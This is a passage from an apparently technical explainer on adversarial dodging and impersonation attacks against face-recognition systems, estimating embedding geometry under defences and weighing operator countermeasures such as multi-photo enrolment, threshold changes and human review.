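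For the PGD-AT version of ArcFace, this gives an average similarity of about 0.54 for genuine pairs and 0.15 for impostor pairs. At the threshold of 0.357, which gave the best accuracy, dodging would have to turn the embedding by about 11.7 degrees and impersonation by about 12.4. For CosFace, the turns are about 8.7 and 9.5 degrees. So the two attacks start almost equally far from the threshold, whereas in the example for an ordinary model, dodging starts much farther away.

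These estimates agree with the RobFR measurements, where dodging became slightly easier than impersonation on both defended models. The higher error rates on clean pairs were measured, but the average similarities are estimates, and their role in the reversal is inferred. If this explanation is right, adversarial training made the model less sensitive to pixel changes but also left genuine pairs closer to the threshold for a match.

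However, the reversal doesn't require adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads each picture before recognition. It kept 99.4% accuracy on clean pairs, but dodging was easier than impersonation, needing a median change of 4.56 brightness steps compared with 4.77. With JPEG compression, impersonation was still easier, at 2.23 steps compared with 2.77 for dodging. Random resizing can make an attacker's gradients less reliable, which may have contributed to the reversal.

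A model can recognise nearly all clean pairs even when many are close to the threshold. The undefended ResNet in the StyleAT tests recognised 100% of clean pairs from VGG-Face and 99.1% from LFW. Shapira and colleagues found that the smallest DiffPrivate edits reduced its accuracy to 77.4% on VGG-Face but left it at 99.1% on LFW. The VGG-Face pairs may have started closer to the threshold, although DiffPrivate might also have reproduced those photographs less faithfully. Reporting how far clean pairs lie from the threshold would help settle this.

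EAD is harder to explain this way. Its accuracy on clean faces was slightly higher than the undefended model's, so nothing suggests that its genuine pairs had moved closer to the threshold. The glasses may have hidden useful parts of the face, or the camera's unpredictable path may have left the attack poorly aimed, but the published tests can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### How one face can match two people

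An ordinary classifier gives each face one name, so a successful impersonation is also a successful dodge. A system that compares embeddings can match one face to two people, so an impersonation can succeed without also being a dodge. Zhou and colleagues call such a face a multi-identity sample in their 2024 study of impersonation and dodging.

Suppose the enrolled embeddings of two people are perpendicular. An embedding halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to both is about 0.71. That is well above a threshold of 0.3, so it matches both people. At that threshold, one embedding could match as many as 11 people whose embeddings are all perpendicular to one another, though perhaps no realistic face would produce it. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit is three or four people, depending on whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as a match.

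An impersonator usually passes through this shared region. In the earlier example, the attacker's photograph starts at a similarity of 0.7 to their own enrolled image and 0 to the victim's. If the two enrolled embeddings are also perpendicular and the attack turns the photograph straight towards the victim, then at a similarity of $s$ to the victim, the similarity to the attacker is

$$0.7\sqrt{1-s^2}$$

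At a threshold of 0.3, the picture still has a similarity of 0.67 to the attacker when it first matches the victim. It doesn't stop matching the attacker until its similarity to the victim reaches about 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, it stops matching the attacker when its similarity to the victim reaches about 0.70.

This explains why impersonation attacks with full access to the model often dodge as well, because they can keep moving the picture's embedding towards the victim's long after the first match. A transferred attack may only just cross the victim's threshold on the unseen model. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation based on the two boundaries a picture has to cross.

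The method first optimises for both dodging and impersonation, then removes the smallest pixel changes and uses those positions for changes that favour dodging. When 20% of the changes were removed this way, dodging success on an unseen FaceNet model fell only from 26.5% to 24.8%, compared with 4.4% when the same share was removed at random. In the strongest reported combination with MobileFace as the surrogate, dodging succeeded 44.9% of the time on FaceNet and 17.5% on IR152, while impersonation on the unseen models averaged 37.8%.

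After accepting a face, a system could check whether it also matches another enrolled person and treat a second match as a warning sign. This check would work only if the attacker was also enrolled. Twins and other people who look alike would cause false alarms, and the attacker could respond by trying to dodge while impersonating someone else.

### What an operator can change

**Enrolling several photographs** helps against dodging if the system averages their embeddings. Suppose it enrols five photographs, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.7, as does each of them with a new photograph. The new photograph then has a similarity of about 0.80 to the average. At a threshold of 0.3, a dodger must turn the new photograph's embedding by about 36 degrees, compared with 27 with a single enrolled photograph. A stranger whose embedding is perpendicular to all five is also perpendicular to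 their average, so an impersonator must still turn the embedding by 17.5 degrees. The operator could instead raise the threshold to about 0.45, so that the dodger would again need 27 degrees and the impersonator would need about 26.

This result comes from a calculation rather than a test on a defended model. Photographs taken on the same day would add less information, and the police may have only one old picture of a wanted person. Kim and colleagues note that thresholds for averaged embeddings don't carry over to single photographs, so the operator would also need to recalibrate the threshold. Accepting a match with any one of the five photographs is simpler than averaging but can multiply the false match rate by up to five.

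**Resetting the threshold after defence training** can recover many genuine matches, but it may also produce too many false ones. For the PGD-AT version of ArcFace, moving from the strict threshold to the most accurate one removed about three quarters of the false non-matches but raised the false match rate from 0.1% to 7.2%. On a watchlist of 18,000 people, that would mean an average of about 1,300 false matches per passer-by, and even the strict threshold would produce about 18. A new threshold can improve the balance between the two errors, but it can't make a weak embedding accurate enough for a large search.

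Refusing heavily covered faces would stop some mask and sticker attacks at a door or during an online identity check, where the system can ask for another picture. A 20% limit on how much of the picture is covered would block the FACESEC masks but not the glasses used against EAD, which covered 8%. It would not stop attacks that use faint noise or edited faces. It would also turn away people wearing medical masks, bandages or religious coverings, so the operator would need another way to identify them. At a street camera, a refusal achieves little unless someone stops the person.

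**Human review** is better suited to catching impersonation than dodging. Kim and colleagues generated faces that often looked unlike their targets even when Rekognition scored them above 99, so a reviewer who compared the pictures might notice the difference. Small pixel changes also leave the attacker's own face visible. Review takes staff time and adds delay, and reviewers can make mistakes. They also can't notice a mismatch if they see only the score.

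A successful dodge produces no match for a person to review. The operator could have someone review near misses instead, but a large watchlist would produce too many. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, lowering the alert threshold from 0.52 to 0.45 would increase false matches about twentyfold. With 18,000 people on the list, they would rise from about one for every 55 passers-by to about one for every three. Reviewing near misses is more practical for one-to-one checks, though people can also fail to recognise an edited face, as they often did in the StyleAT study.
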